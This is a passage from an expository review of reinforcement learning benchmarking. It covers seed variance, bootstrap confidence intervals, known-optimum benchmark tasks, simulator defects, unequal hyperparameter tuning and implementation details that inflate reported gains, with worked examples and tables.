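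One explanation is that a more flexible model has more to learn. Korkmaz starts from a known result about simpler, linear models. It concerns regret, which is the total reward an agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best possible policy. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the regret in the hardest cases grows like

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I K,$$

where $d$ is the number of quantities the model has to learn and $I$ measures the error that remains because the model is too simple. The first part is the cost of learning, and it matters most early on. The second part never stops growing at the same rate, so it dominates in the end.

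For example, suppose a small model has $d = 10$ and $I = 0.1$, and a large one has $d = 100$ and $I = 0.001$. After 10,000 episodes the formula gives about 4,200 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million episodes it gives about 326,000 and 110,000. The large model's value becomes lower than the small one's after roughly 86,000 episodes.

Korkmaz proves that the ranking of algorithms can reverse when data is limited. She also concludes that performance with plenty of data carries no relevant information about performance with little. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because it concerns specially constructed tasks and linear models, and because two rankings can differ and still be related.

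Her experiments also leave some doubt about the size of the effect. Dueling DQN has the highest median on the small budget, but C51 has a slightly higher mean (0.31 against 0.29), and Double DQN has a higher mean than either. All the algorithms used settings from an agent called DrQ, which contains a dueling network, so those settings may have suited Dueling DQN better than the other algorithms.

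The size of a reported improvement depends on the baseline. DrQ trains a dueling network on altered copies of the game screens, and its developers reported an 82% improvement over a version of Rainbow adapted to small budgets. Korkmaz compared it with a plain dueling network instead, and the improvement shrank to 11%. When she used the scores from a later reproduction of DrQ, the plain network was 15% ahead. The developers had compared DrQ with an adaptation of Rainbow, the best agent at 200 million frames, but not with the simpler network they had built on.

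Korkmaz sees the same assumption in the choice of the 26 games in Atari 100k. Kaiser and colleagues selected games on which either their own method or Rainbow performed relatively well. Games that favour other approaches to learning from little data may therefore be missing from the benchmark.

### Tasks with a known best score

Even a fair ranking does not show whether the winner is good, because nobody knows the best possible score on most benchmarks. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*. They first choose what the lowest possible cost should be from every starting state, then construct a task for which that choice is correct.

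For a one-dimensional example, suppose the state is a number $s$ that the agent should keep near zero, and each step carries a penalty of $s^2 + a^2$, where $a$ is the force the agent applies. Each step's penalty is weighted 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. The designer wants the lowest possible total penalty to be $2s^2$. If the next state is $cs + a$, then $c$ must be about 1.25, so the state grows by a quarter at each step if the agent does nothing. The best action is then $a = -0.80s$, which brings the next state to $0.45s$. The total penalty is $s^2 + 0.64s^2 + 0.9 \times 2 \times (0.45s)^2$, which rounds to the intended $2s^2$. Adding random noise raises the minimum penalty by a constant but leaves the best action unchanged.

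Ibrahim and colleagues used a many-dimensional version of this method to build tasks that resemble robot arms and vehicles, then trained five standard algorithms on them. The table shows the average excess cost as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, so 0 is perfect and 1 means twice the minimum.

| Algorithm | Arm, varied starting states | Arm, one starting state | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
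| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 |

An ordinary benchmark would show that TD3 won the first test, but not that its cost was about 60 times the minimum. TD3 fell from first place to last when every episode began in the same state, yet many papers barely mention how their episodes start.

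The figures are uncertain. PPO's average of 332, for instance, has a 95% confidence interval from 49 to 845. PPO and A2C also had more training than the other algorithms on the vehicle task, though this did not help A2C much. The construction works only for tasks with quadratic costs and simple random noise, so a good result on these tasks may not hold elsewhere.

In October 2026, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues extended the method to tasks with abrupt changes and tasks where the agent cannot observe everything (*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*). When the agent cannot observe everything, they compare it with the best policy that uses the same observations. A policy that sees the hidden state would be an unfair standard, because the agent could fall short of it without making any mistake.

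When the optimum for each task is known, researchers can also measure how consistently an algorithm performs across tasks. Ouerdane and colleagues describe a test on 160 generated tasks, in which two versions of PPO differed only in the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the network's weights. Each version trained on 80 tasks. The variance of their costs, relative to the minimum on each task, differed by a factor of 2.6. This shows that the choice of optimiser affected how reliably PPO came close to the optimum, but not that either optimiser was better on average.

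### When the simulator is wrong

A benchmark score can also be wrong because of mistakes in the simulator. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (November 2026), Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach audited their own benchmark, in which five agents send electric cars to charging stations in simulations of Rabat and Tangier. They found five defects, none of which crashed the simulation or produced results that looked wrong.

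One defect almost removed the penalty for long detours. The software scaled distances to between 0 and 1 for the neural networks, but the reward function then divided them by 10,000 again. A simpler agent, which stores its estimates in a table, received the distances in metres, so its penalty was not reduced. The agents in the comparison were therefore optimizing different rewards.

Another defect penalised the agent at every time step while a car was being turned away, instead of once per car, which inflated the count of rejected cars by a factor of up to 125. A third came from a shared random number generator. Agents that used more random numbers for their own learning changed which charging stations broke down, so two agents with the same seed faced different conditions. A fourth was a limit on rewards that applied outside the experiment it was meant for. The fifth was that the networks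 received different inputs from those documented, which changed about one in six of the agents' preferred actions.

Such defects don't always change a conclusion. Moumni and colleagues fixed the random number problem, carried out 56 new runs, and reached the same verdict on the affected comparison. Their audit covers only one project, so it can't show how common these defects are. They also offer an eight-item checklist, which caught two new defects when they later regenerated their results but missed three others.

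### Is Atari saturated?

Within the usual training budget, only some Atari games have little room left to show improvement, although many researchers now consider the benchmark saturated. Pong has a maximum score that agents already reach, and time limits create an artificial maximum in some other games. But after 200 million frames, BTR with RISE still scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge, and the median scores that Toromanoff and colleagues measured in 2019 were about 3% of the world record.

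Castro argues that playing Atari well was never the goal, though he accepts that Atari may have outlived its usefulness if that is all researchers want. They want methods that they can apply to other problems, so they need to understand why an algorithm works on some games and fails on others. A familiar benchmark helps because reviewers know its quirks and can compare new results with years of earlier ones, game by game. Atari is also easy to adapt, and researchers have built versions with continuous joystick movements, partly hidden screens and several players.

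This is a good argument for using Atari to study how algorithms behave, but it doesn't make a small rise in the median score more informative. Castro's own experiments show that changing the settings can easily produce such a rise.

He also argues that Atari is less prone to experimenter bias than newer benchmarks, because professional designers made the games to entertain people rather than to test learning algorithms. His argument applies to the games themselves, but not to the clipped rewards, repeated moves and early endings, which reinforcement learning researchers added.

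## Would the same result appear if the experiment were run again?

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with quite different scores, so a published ranking may change when someone repeats the experiment, even if the benchmark is sound. How likely this is depends on what the second experiment keeps the same.

The narrowest check is whether rerunning the original code with the original seeds produces the published numbers. It may not. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained an Atari agent twice with the same 100 seeds and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that training magnifies.

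Repeating the experiment with new seeds tests whether luck produced the result. Most of the evidence below concerns this kind of repetition.

The most demanding check is for another team to write its own version of the method, which tests whether the published description contains everything that matters. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 study of 255 machine learning papers in which 63.5% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 85% when the original researchers helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Researchers with solid results may have been more willing to help, so the gap may not be due only to their advice. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since different public versions of one algorithm can get very different scores.

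### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration of seed noise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ten times with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They changed only the seed between runs, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group.

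The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, had reported the same split a little earlier, along with a similar one for Hopper, in which the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

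The figure of 0.0016 exaggerates how unusual the HalfCheetah split was. It is an average over tests along the whole learning curve, and neighbouring points on the curve are not independent. Ten runs can also be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided division, with the five best runs on one side, would come up in 0.8% of random splits. The experiment shows that an average of five runs can be badly misleading, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

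Five runs were also too few for some real comparisons. On Walker2d, a simulated walker, Henderson and colleagues found that an algorithm called ACKTR scored 44% higher than another called DDPG. But the 95% confidence interval for the improvement, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −81% to +112%. The number of runs needed depends on the algorithm and the task. TRPO's scores on Hopper varied much less, so five runs gave a more precise estimate, with an interval of 2,854 to 3,076.

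Some researchers made the problem worse by running an algorithm several times and averaging only the best few runs. Islam and colleagues found code in a public software library that searches for the best random seed.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains the choice of how many seeds to use in terms of two errors. A false positive means claiming that two methods differ when they don't, and a false negative means failing to detect a real difference.

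"How Many Random Seeds?" begins with an example of a false positive. It compares two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, both produced by the same DDPG code, and reports a p-value of 0.031 and a 95% interval of 259 to 1,564 points for the difference.

Their next example compares two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. In a pilot with five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, a difference of 1,382 points. The standard deviations, which measure the spread between runs, were 1,341 and 990. If the true difference is 1,382, how often would an experiment of this size detect it?

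The uncertainty in the difference between two averages of five runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1341^2 + 990^2}{5}} \approx 745.$$

The expected difference of 1,382 is 1.85 times this uncertainty of 745. With so few runs, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a ratio of about 1.88, so it would miss the difference about half the time. Colas and colleagues calculate a false-negative rate of 51%. With ten runs of each version, the uncertainty falls to 527, the expected ratio rises to 2.62 and the required ratio falls to 1.74. This reduces the false-negative rate to 19%. When Colas and colleagues used ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

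A common approximation gives the number of runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$, when the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$:

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many runs. The same arithmetic applies to language models, where *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point gain requires about 99 seeds per method.

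In theory, using more runs reduces false negatives but doesn't change the false-positive rate, which the researcher usually sets at 5%. Even so, published findings are less trustworthy when they come from experiments with few runs. Suppose one in ten new ideas produces a gain as large as the one in the DDPG example, and the rest have no effect. If researchers test 100 ideas with five runs per method, about five real gains will pass the test along with four or five false ones, so nearly half of the apparent improvements will be false. With ten runs per method, eight real gains will pass, and the share of false ones will drop to about 36%.

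The 5% false-positive rate may not hold in small experiments. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test result indicated a difference between the groups. With groups of five, one common test gave a false positive about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, used in the worked example, had a rate closer to 5% but still above it.

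A small pilot can also mislead a researcher who uses it to plan the main experiment. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is too low on average and sometimes much too low. In one calculation in "How Many Random Seeds?" (Colas et al., 2018), a bad underestimate led to a plan for seven runs when the experiment needed 17. The paper recommends at least 20 runs in the pilot, which is more than most papers use in the experiment itself.

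Using only a few runs is especially risky when an algorithm usually works but sometimes fails completely. The invented method B in the first section failed in three runs out of ten. A method that fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of showing no failures in three runs, and a 17% chance of showing none in five. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when the scores are heavily skewed. They add that a narrow confidence interval around the average shows only that the average is estimated precisely. Individual agents may still vary widely, which matters to someone who can train only one.

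### A hundred runs of five Atari agents

Agarwal and colleagues measured how seed noise affects scores on Atari 100k, using five influential agents built on Rainbow: DrQ, DER, OTR, CURL and SPR. DER and OTR are versions of Rainbow adapted to small amounts of training data, while CURL and SPR add extra learning tasks that help the network extract useful information from the game's images. Published scores on the benchmark mostly came from three or five runs per game.

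The study used 100 runs of each agent on each of the 26 games. With a second version of DrQ and some extra runs of DER, the total was 18,200 training runs, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. For each agent, the study drew a small set at random from the 100 runs and calculated the score a paper would have reported from it, repeating this 100,000 times to see how much the score varied.

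The median human-normalised scores varied a lot. OTR had a higher published median than DER, for example, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be the better agent. The medians only became reasonably stable at 50 to 100 runs per game, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

Another test compared SPR with an imaginary agent whose scores were SPR's own scores raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, it took 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. When SPR was compared with itself, the two medians could differ by 20%, even with 100 runs each.

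Researchers average the runs on each game and then take the median across games. With few runs, this median is also biased, meaning that it is too high or too low on average.

Suppose an agent plays three games. It always scores 0.1 on the first and 0.6 on the second, and it scores 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability on the third. Its average scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, so its true median is 0.5. With a single run on each game, the median is 0.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.4. If a second agent always scored 0.4 and 0.9 on the first two games and had the same scores on the third, its true median would also be 0.5, but its single-run medians would average 0.6. The bias depends on the agent, so it doesn't cancel out when agents are compared.

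SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs. Its average improvement over DrQ was 0.08, so the number of runs could account for more than a third of the apparent gain.

The study found similar problems on larger benchmarks. After 200 million frames of Atari, the intervals for C51 and for DQN with a newer optimiser overlapped considerably, although researchers considered C51 much stronger. Rainbow's original scores came from a single run per game. On the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. On Procgen, one method had only a 40–50% chance of outscoring an older method on a randomly chosen game, despite a published claim of improvement.

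These findings cast more doubt on individual papers than on the long-term trend. Seed noise that moves a median by 20% could easily account for the gain in a typical paper, but not for the 14-fold rise from DQN to MEME.

Later accounts sometimes exaggerate this evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that Agarwal and colleagues found a false-positive rate above 50% for five-run comparisons on Atari 100k, but they reported no such rate.

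### How CURL overtook DER

More runs can't fix a comparison that scores two agents differently. For each agent, the CURL paper reported the highest score from ten evaluations during training. DER's published score was not a maximum of this kind, so CURL appeared to be better.

When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's scoring rule to DER, DER's score was far higher than CURL's published one. DER also beat CURL when they scored both agents at the end of training. The published ranking, which put CURL above DER, was therefore wrong.

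If ten evaluations differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In a real run the agent also changes between evaluations, so the maximum reflects both luck and real differences in the policy.

Another agent, SUNRISE, benefited from a similar rule. Its developers tried eight combinations of settings on each game, with three runs each, and reported the best result for that game. Agarwal and colleagues did the same for DER, but varied only a dummy setting that had no effect. Choosing the best of eight identical combinations raised DER's score enough to account for much of SUNRISE's advantage.

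Training ten agents and keeping the best is a different method from training one, and it uses ten times the data. A user could do the same, which is a possible defence of reporting only the best run, but one set of ten runs is only a single trial of that method.

Reporting the final policy also has a drawback, because agents often get worse during training and the last policy may be much weaker than an earlier one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, using a standard algorithm on simulated control tasks. They found that both common choices, the final policy and the policy that scored best in occasional evaluations, could be considerably worse than the best policy reached during training. They recommend choosing the policy in a separate validation step. If researchers then measure the chosen policy on new episodes, lucky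 scores from the selection step won't inflate the reported result.

### Confidence intervals from a handful of runs

Few researchers can afford 100 runs per game, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty that remains after three to ten. Their main tool is the stratified bootstrap, which uses the variation among the existing runs to estimate how much a repeated experiment might differ. For an agent with ten runs on each of 26 games, it works as follows:

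1. For each game, draw ten scores at random from that game's ten runs. Put each score back after drawing it, so some runs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the overall score from these 260 numbers, exactly as for the real data.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

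Suppose an agent scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in three runs of one game, and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 in three runs of another. Its overall mean is 0.85. One random draw might be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 from the first game and 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5 from the second, which gives a mean of 0.95. Another might be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 from the first and 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 from the second, which gives 0.65. The spread of many such means indicates how uncertain the 0.85 is.

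"Stratified" means that the draws are made within each game, so every game stays in the total. The interval therefore describes how the score might vary with new seeds on the same games. Using different games could change the score much more, and intervals that allow for this are much wider.

Resampling can't produce outcomes that never occurred in the recorded runs. If an agent fails in one run out of ten but succeeded in all three recorded runs, no resample will contain a failure. Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals against 200 runs of DER. With ten runs per game, the 95% intervals for the overall scores contained the 200-run value about 95% of the time. With three runs, they were too narrow. Intervals for individual games were often too narrow even with 30 runs, because each uses data from only one game instead of all 26.

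### Eight scores and four summaries

An interval is calculated around a summary score, and the choice of summary can change which agent looks best. Suppose eight runs have human-normalised scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 12.

Only one of the eight runs beat the human reference, yet the mean is 14.1 / 8, or 1.76, which suggests the agent is well above human level. The median is halfway between 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.25. The interquartile mean leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores, which gives (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.275.

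Another summary, the optimality gap, is the average amount by which the runs fall short of a target, so lower is better. Runs that meet or exceed the target count as zero. For a target of 1, the shortfalls here are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 0.61.

The table shows how each summary responds when some of the scores change.

| Change to the scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
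|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.61 |
| 12 becomes 1.2 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 becomes 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| Both zeros become 0.1 | 1.79 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.59 |

The interquartile mean excludes the huge score that dominates the mean, but unlike the median it reflects the change from 0.5 to 0.9. It is also more stable than the median. For SPR, the expected median changed by 0.05 between three and 100 runs, while the expected interquartile mean changed by 0.006.

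The interquartile mean doesn't change when the worst runs improve but stay in the bottom quarter. On Atari 100k, the bottom quarter is large enough to include every run on six of the 26 games. A new method could make the first progress on six games where every earlier agent failed, and its interquartile mean might stay the same. It might also stay the same if a new method did worse on those games.

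A performance profile shows the fraction of runs that exceeded each possible score, so researchers don't have to choose a single summary. In the example, 75% of runs scored above 0, 50% above 0.25, 25% above 0.5 and 12.5% above 1. On a curve of these fractions, the zeros appear on the left and the one very high score appears as a long tail on the right.

If one agent's curve is higher everywhere, that agent is better by any reasonable summary, but the curves often cross. In the 200-million-frame results that Agarwal and colleagues examined, more runs of an agent called IQN than of Rainbow scored above twice the human reference, but fewer scored above most lower thresholds. Which agent is better depends on whether one cares more about very high scores or about avoiding poor ones.

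### Have checklists and shared code helped?

Conferences have also tried to change how researchers work. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asked for code with accepted papers, required a checklist about methods and results, and organised a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers.

Pineau and colleagues report that the share of papers with code in their final version rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers. But on the checklist, researchers marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36% of submissions, even though only 9% were mainly theoretical. About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful.

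Pineau and colleagues say they had no conclusive evidence that papers had improved. Shared code makes errors easier to find, but a paper can release all its code and still base its claim on three lucky runs. Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 findings suggest that this was still common two years later.

Nobody seems to have counted how many recent papers use enough runs, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from individual examples. These suggest that reporting has improved more than the number of runs. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, calls the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals the "community accepted way" to report results, and uses five seeds. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teaches bootstrap intervals and calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Yet the 2026 Pong study by Lu and colleagues retrained its agents with one seed each.

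Some researchers use many more seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 50 training seeds for every variant it compares. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, includes a test of how many seeds its tasks need. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was unclear for most of training. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. The main results use ten seeds, which narrows the interval to about ±5% on the easiest tasks but only to ±30% on the hardest.

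### Is sound benchmarking affordable?

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that reliable benchmarking takes too much computation to be the main evidence for new algorithms. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. This gave them nearly exact averages, which they could use to check the conclusions of smaller experiments.

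When every task was weighted equally, the bootstrap intervals became reliable only at around 100 runs per algorithm and task. Reliable intervals can still overlap, so finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs. It took the most runs when the leading algorithms performed similarly, or when the task weights were chosen so that no algorithm could win just because the weighting favoured it.

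A hundred runs are feasible for tasks that take seconds. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that running an algorithm five times on each of about 50 Atari games, for the full 200 million frames, takes more than 1,000 days of GPU time. A hundred runs per game would take over 20,000 days, or about 55 years on one GPU.

Jordan and colleagues want researchers to rely more on "scientific testing", by which they mean controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. They surveyed 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 91% included benchmark comparisons, while 35% included experiments of this kind.

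One example concerns exploration bonuses, extra rewards that encourage an agent to try unfamiliar actions. The experiment used a small grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. When the bonus was too small, the agent settled for the nearer reward. When it was very large, the agent practically ignored both rewards until the bonus had faded. The experiment shows what goes wrong when the bonus is too small or too large, and suggests that the right size depends on the rewards in the task, whereas a benchmark would have shown how well one bonus size worked.

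Such experiments also have limits. The four-room agent stored its estimates in a table, and a neural network might behave differently. Jordan and colleagues also used 100 runs per condition, which took little computation only because the task was tiny. For large systems, they suggest questions that a single run can answer, such as how much each of several exploration methods improves the same partly trained agent over a short period. The answers explain an algorithm's behaviour in that run but don't show how often the algorithm succeeds. They would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside controlled experiments, but would make weaker claims based on the results.

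Agarwal and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that better statistics can make small experiments informative enough. They were responding to a proposal by Jordan and others for 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task. They found that bootstrap intervals for overall scores worked well with about ten runs per game, which seems to contradict the later finding that around 100 are necessary.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups held their intervals to different standards. Agarwal and colleagues checked one 95% interval at a time, for one agent on 26 games. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, so they set each at about 99.96% confidence, and a bootstrap from a few runs is least reliable at such extreme levels. They also counted two algorithms as tied if their intervals overlapped, which is a strict rule because intervals can overlap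 even when the data show a clear difference. For two equally variable algorithms, separating the intervals takes about twice as many runs as establishing the difference directly.

Ten runs can support a claim that one agent clearly beats another on a large set of games, but usually not a full ranking of eight similar algorithms. The number of runs needed depends most on the size of the gain. By the approximation given earlier, detecting a gain on a single task takes about seven runs per method if the gain is one and a half times the spread between runs, and about 256 if it is a quarter of the spread.

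## Does a gain come from the new algorithm or from tuning and code?

Hundreds of runs can show that one agent outscores another, but not why. A new algorithm comes with code and with hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate. If researchers tune these settings for their own method but copy the older method's settings from an earlier paper, the gap in scores combines the effects of the new idea and the tuning.

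Tuning can widen the gap through luck alone. Agarwal and colleagues showed this by picking the best of eight identical settings, which raised DER's score. Rerunning the selected setting with new seeds removes this false advantage.

When some settings really do suit a task better, new seeds don't make the comparison fair, and only tuning the baseline equally carefully does. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 16 hyperparameters in DQN, 25 in Rainbow and 34 in Agent57. With just three values each, Rainbow's 25 would allow about 847 billion combinations. Researchers therefore often keep most of the defaults and adjust a few important settings by hand.

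### How Rainbow caught up with SimPLe

SimPLe, the agent that Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns to predict the next screens of a game and trains on its own predictions. They compared it with a version of Rainbow that they had tuned themselves, but for a million steps, ten times as many as the test allowed. Rainbow needed at least twice as many samples to match SimPLe's score on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. These results made a learned model of the game look like the key to learning from little data.

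Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) doubted this in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* because Rainbow, like DQN, already learns repeatedly from a store of past experience. For situations the agent has already visited, that store works like a perfect model, because it returns exactly what happened. The agent should not learn more from an imperfect learned model that starts from the same situations, unless it gets more practice with that model. SimPLe's agent practiced for about 15 million simulated steps per game.

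They made three changes to Rainbow's settings:

- The network updated after every step instead of every fourth step.
- Its learning targets counted the actual rewards from the next 20 steps, instead of three, before relying on the network's own estimate.
- Learning began after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.

With the old settings, Rainbow would make no updates during the first fifth of a 100,000-step budget, then about 20,000 in the rest. The new settings allow about 98,000 updates.

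The retuned Rainbow, which later papers call DER, matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps. By 100,000 steps, its median was about 25% higher than SimPLe's, and it was ahead on 17 of the 26 games. It trained on 3.2 million samples from its memory, far fewer than the number of steps SimPLe simulated. Van Hasselt and colleagues had not tuned it exhaustively.

Kaiser and colleagues then improved SimPLe's results, and the later version of their paper reports a tie, with each method ahead on 13 games. SimPLe was still the first agent to play a variety of Atari games well by training in a learned model, but its earlier lead over Rainbow depended on settings that gave Rainbow too little training.

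### PPO's clipping and the code around it

PPO, a widely used algorithm from 2017, is a simpler successor to TRPO. Where TRPO explicitly limits how far each update can change the policy, PPO removes the incentive to change it too much. It maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average. The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.50, PPO gains by raising it to 0.60 but gains nothing more by raising it to 0.65.

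PPO outscored TRPO, and researchers widely credited PPO's clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found nine other differences in PPO's standard code, which the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards, normalises observations, starts the network from different weights and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training.

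Most of these changes also work with TRPO, so Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without them. Each average below is taken over at least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

An ordinary comparison would include only plain TRPO and full PPO. On Hopper, full PPO scores 470 points higher. Switching from TRPO's update to PPO's accounts for 99 of those points, and the code changes account for the other 371. On Walker2d, PPO without the code changes scores slightly lower than TRPO.

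Engstrom and colleagues estimate two effects on each task. The effect of the algorithm is the larger of the two differences between PPO and TRPO, one measured with the code changes in both and the other with them in neither. It is 242 on Walker2d, 99 on Hopper and 224 on Humanoid. The effect of the code changes is the larger of the differences they make to PPO and to TRPO. It is 557 on Walker2d, about 420 on Hopper and 444 on Humanoid.

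Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the code is the same. Their Humanoid results don't support this, since TRPO with the code changes scored 28% higher than PPO and the confidence intervals are far apart. Unequal tuning may explain part of that gap, because they searched for the best combination of code changes for TRPO but gave PPO the standard combination.

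They then removed the clipping from PPO and searched for the code changes that worked best without it. Compared with full PPO, this version scored about the same on Humanoid (831), slightly lower on Hopper (2,371) and 13% lower on Walker2d (2,867). Clipping therefore helped on at least one task, but PPO could achieve most of its score without it.

Engstrom and colleagues also found that $\rho$ regularly exceeded the clipping limit. At the start of each update the old and new policies are identical, so $\rho$ is 1 and clipping has no effect. A large first step can then carry $\rho$ well past the limit. The overall change in the policy still stayed small, but how that change developed during training depended on the changes to the code.

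### Fifty choices and 250,000 agents

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues tested far more of these details. They built one program with over 50 adjustable choices and trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies. They divided the choices into eight groups, such as network design and normalisation. In each experiment they randomly varied the choices in one group and kept everything else close to PPO's defaults. They ran each combination three times.

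For each option, the study reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a researcher could expect from the best of 20 random tries. An average would have been less useful, because many random combinations of options produce agents that barely learn.

Starting the policy's last layer with much smaller weights, so that the first actions hardly depend on the observation, raised the Humanoid score by 66%. This was one of the largest effects, yet papers rarely mention this detail. Normalising the value estimates was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but clearly lowered scores on Walker2d. Clipping the value estimates made results worse, even though it is one of the nine changes in PPO's standard code.

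The choice of algorithm mattered as well. PPO's objective did better than the five alternatives on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The starting settings may have favoured it, but it also did best on Ant and Humanoid, for which its developers had not originally tuned it. The alternatives did not include TRPO, so this doesn't contradict the earlier table. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the two weakest methods do not limit how far the policy moves. Having some limit seems to matter more than using PPO's particular limit.

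### Simple and old methods as baselines

Comparing deep methods only with each other cannot show that a task needs a deep method. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, tried a much simpler one on the MuJoCo tasks. Their policy has no neural network. Each force is a weighted sum of the simulator's measurements, and the algorithm improves the table of weights $M$ by trial and error:

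$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(r_k^{+} - r_k^{-}\right)\delta_k.$$

Here $\delta_k$ is a random change to the weights. The algorithm runs one episode with a small amount of $\delta_k$ added and one with the same amount subtracted, getting returns $r_k^{+}$ and $r_k^{-}$. It then moves the weights towards the changes that raised the return. The step size is $\alpha$. Dividing by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the returns, keeps the steps from growing as returns rise.

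These are the highest average scores after a million steps:

| Task | Random search | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 361 | 110 | 120 |
| Hopper | 3,047 | 2,300 | 2,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,345 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 894 | 3,500 | 1,000 |

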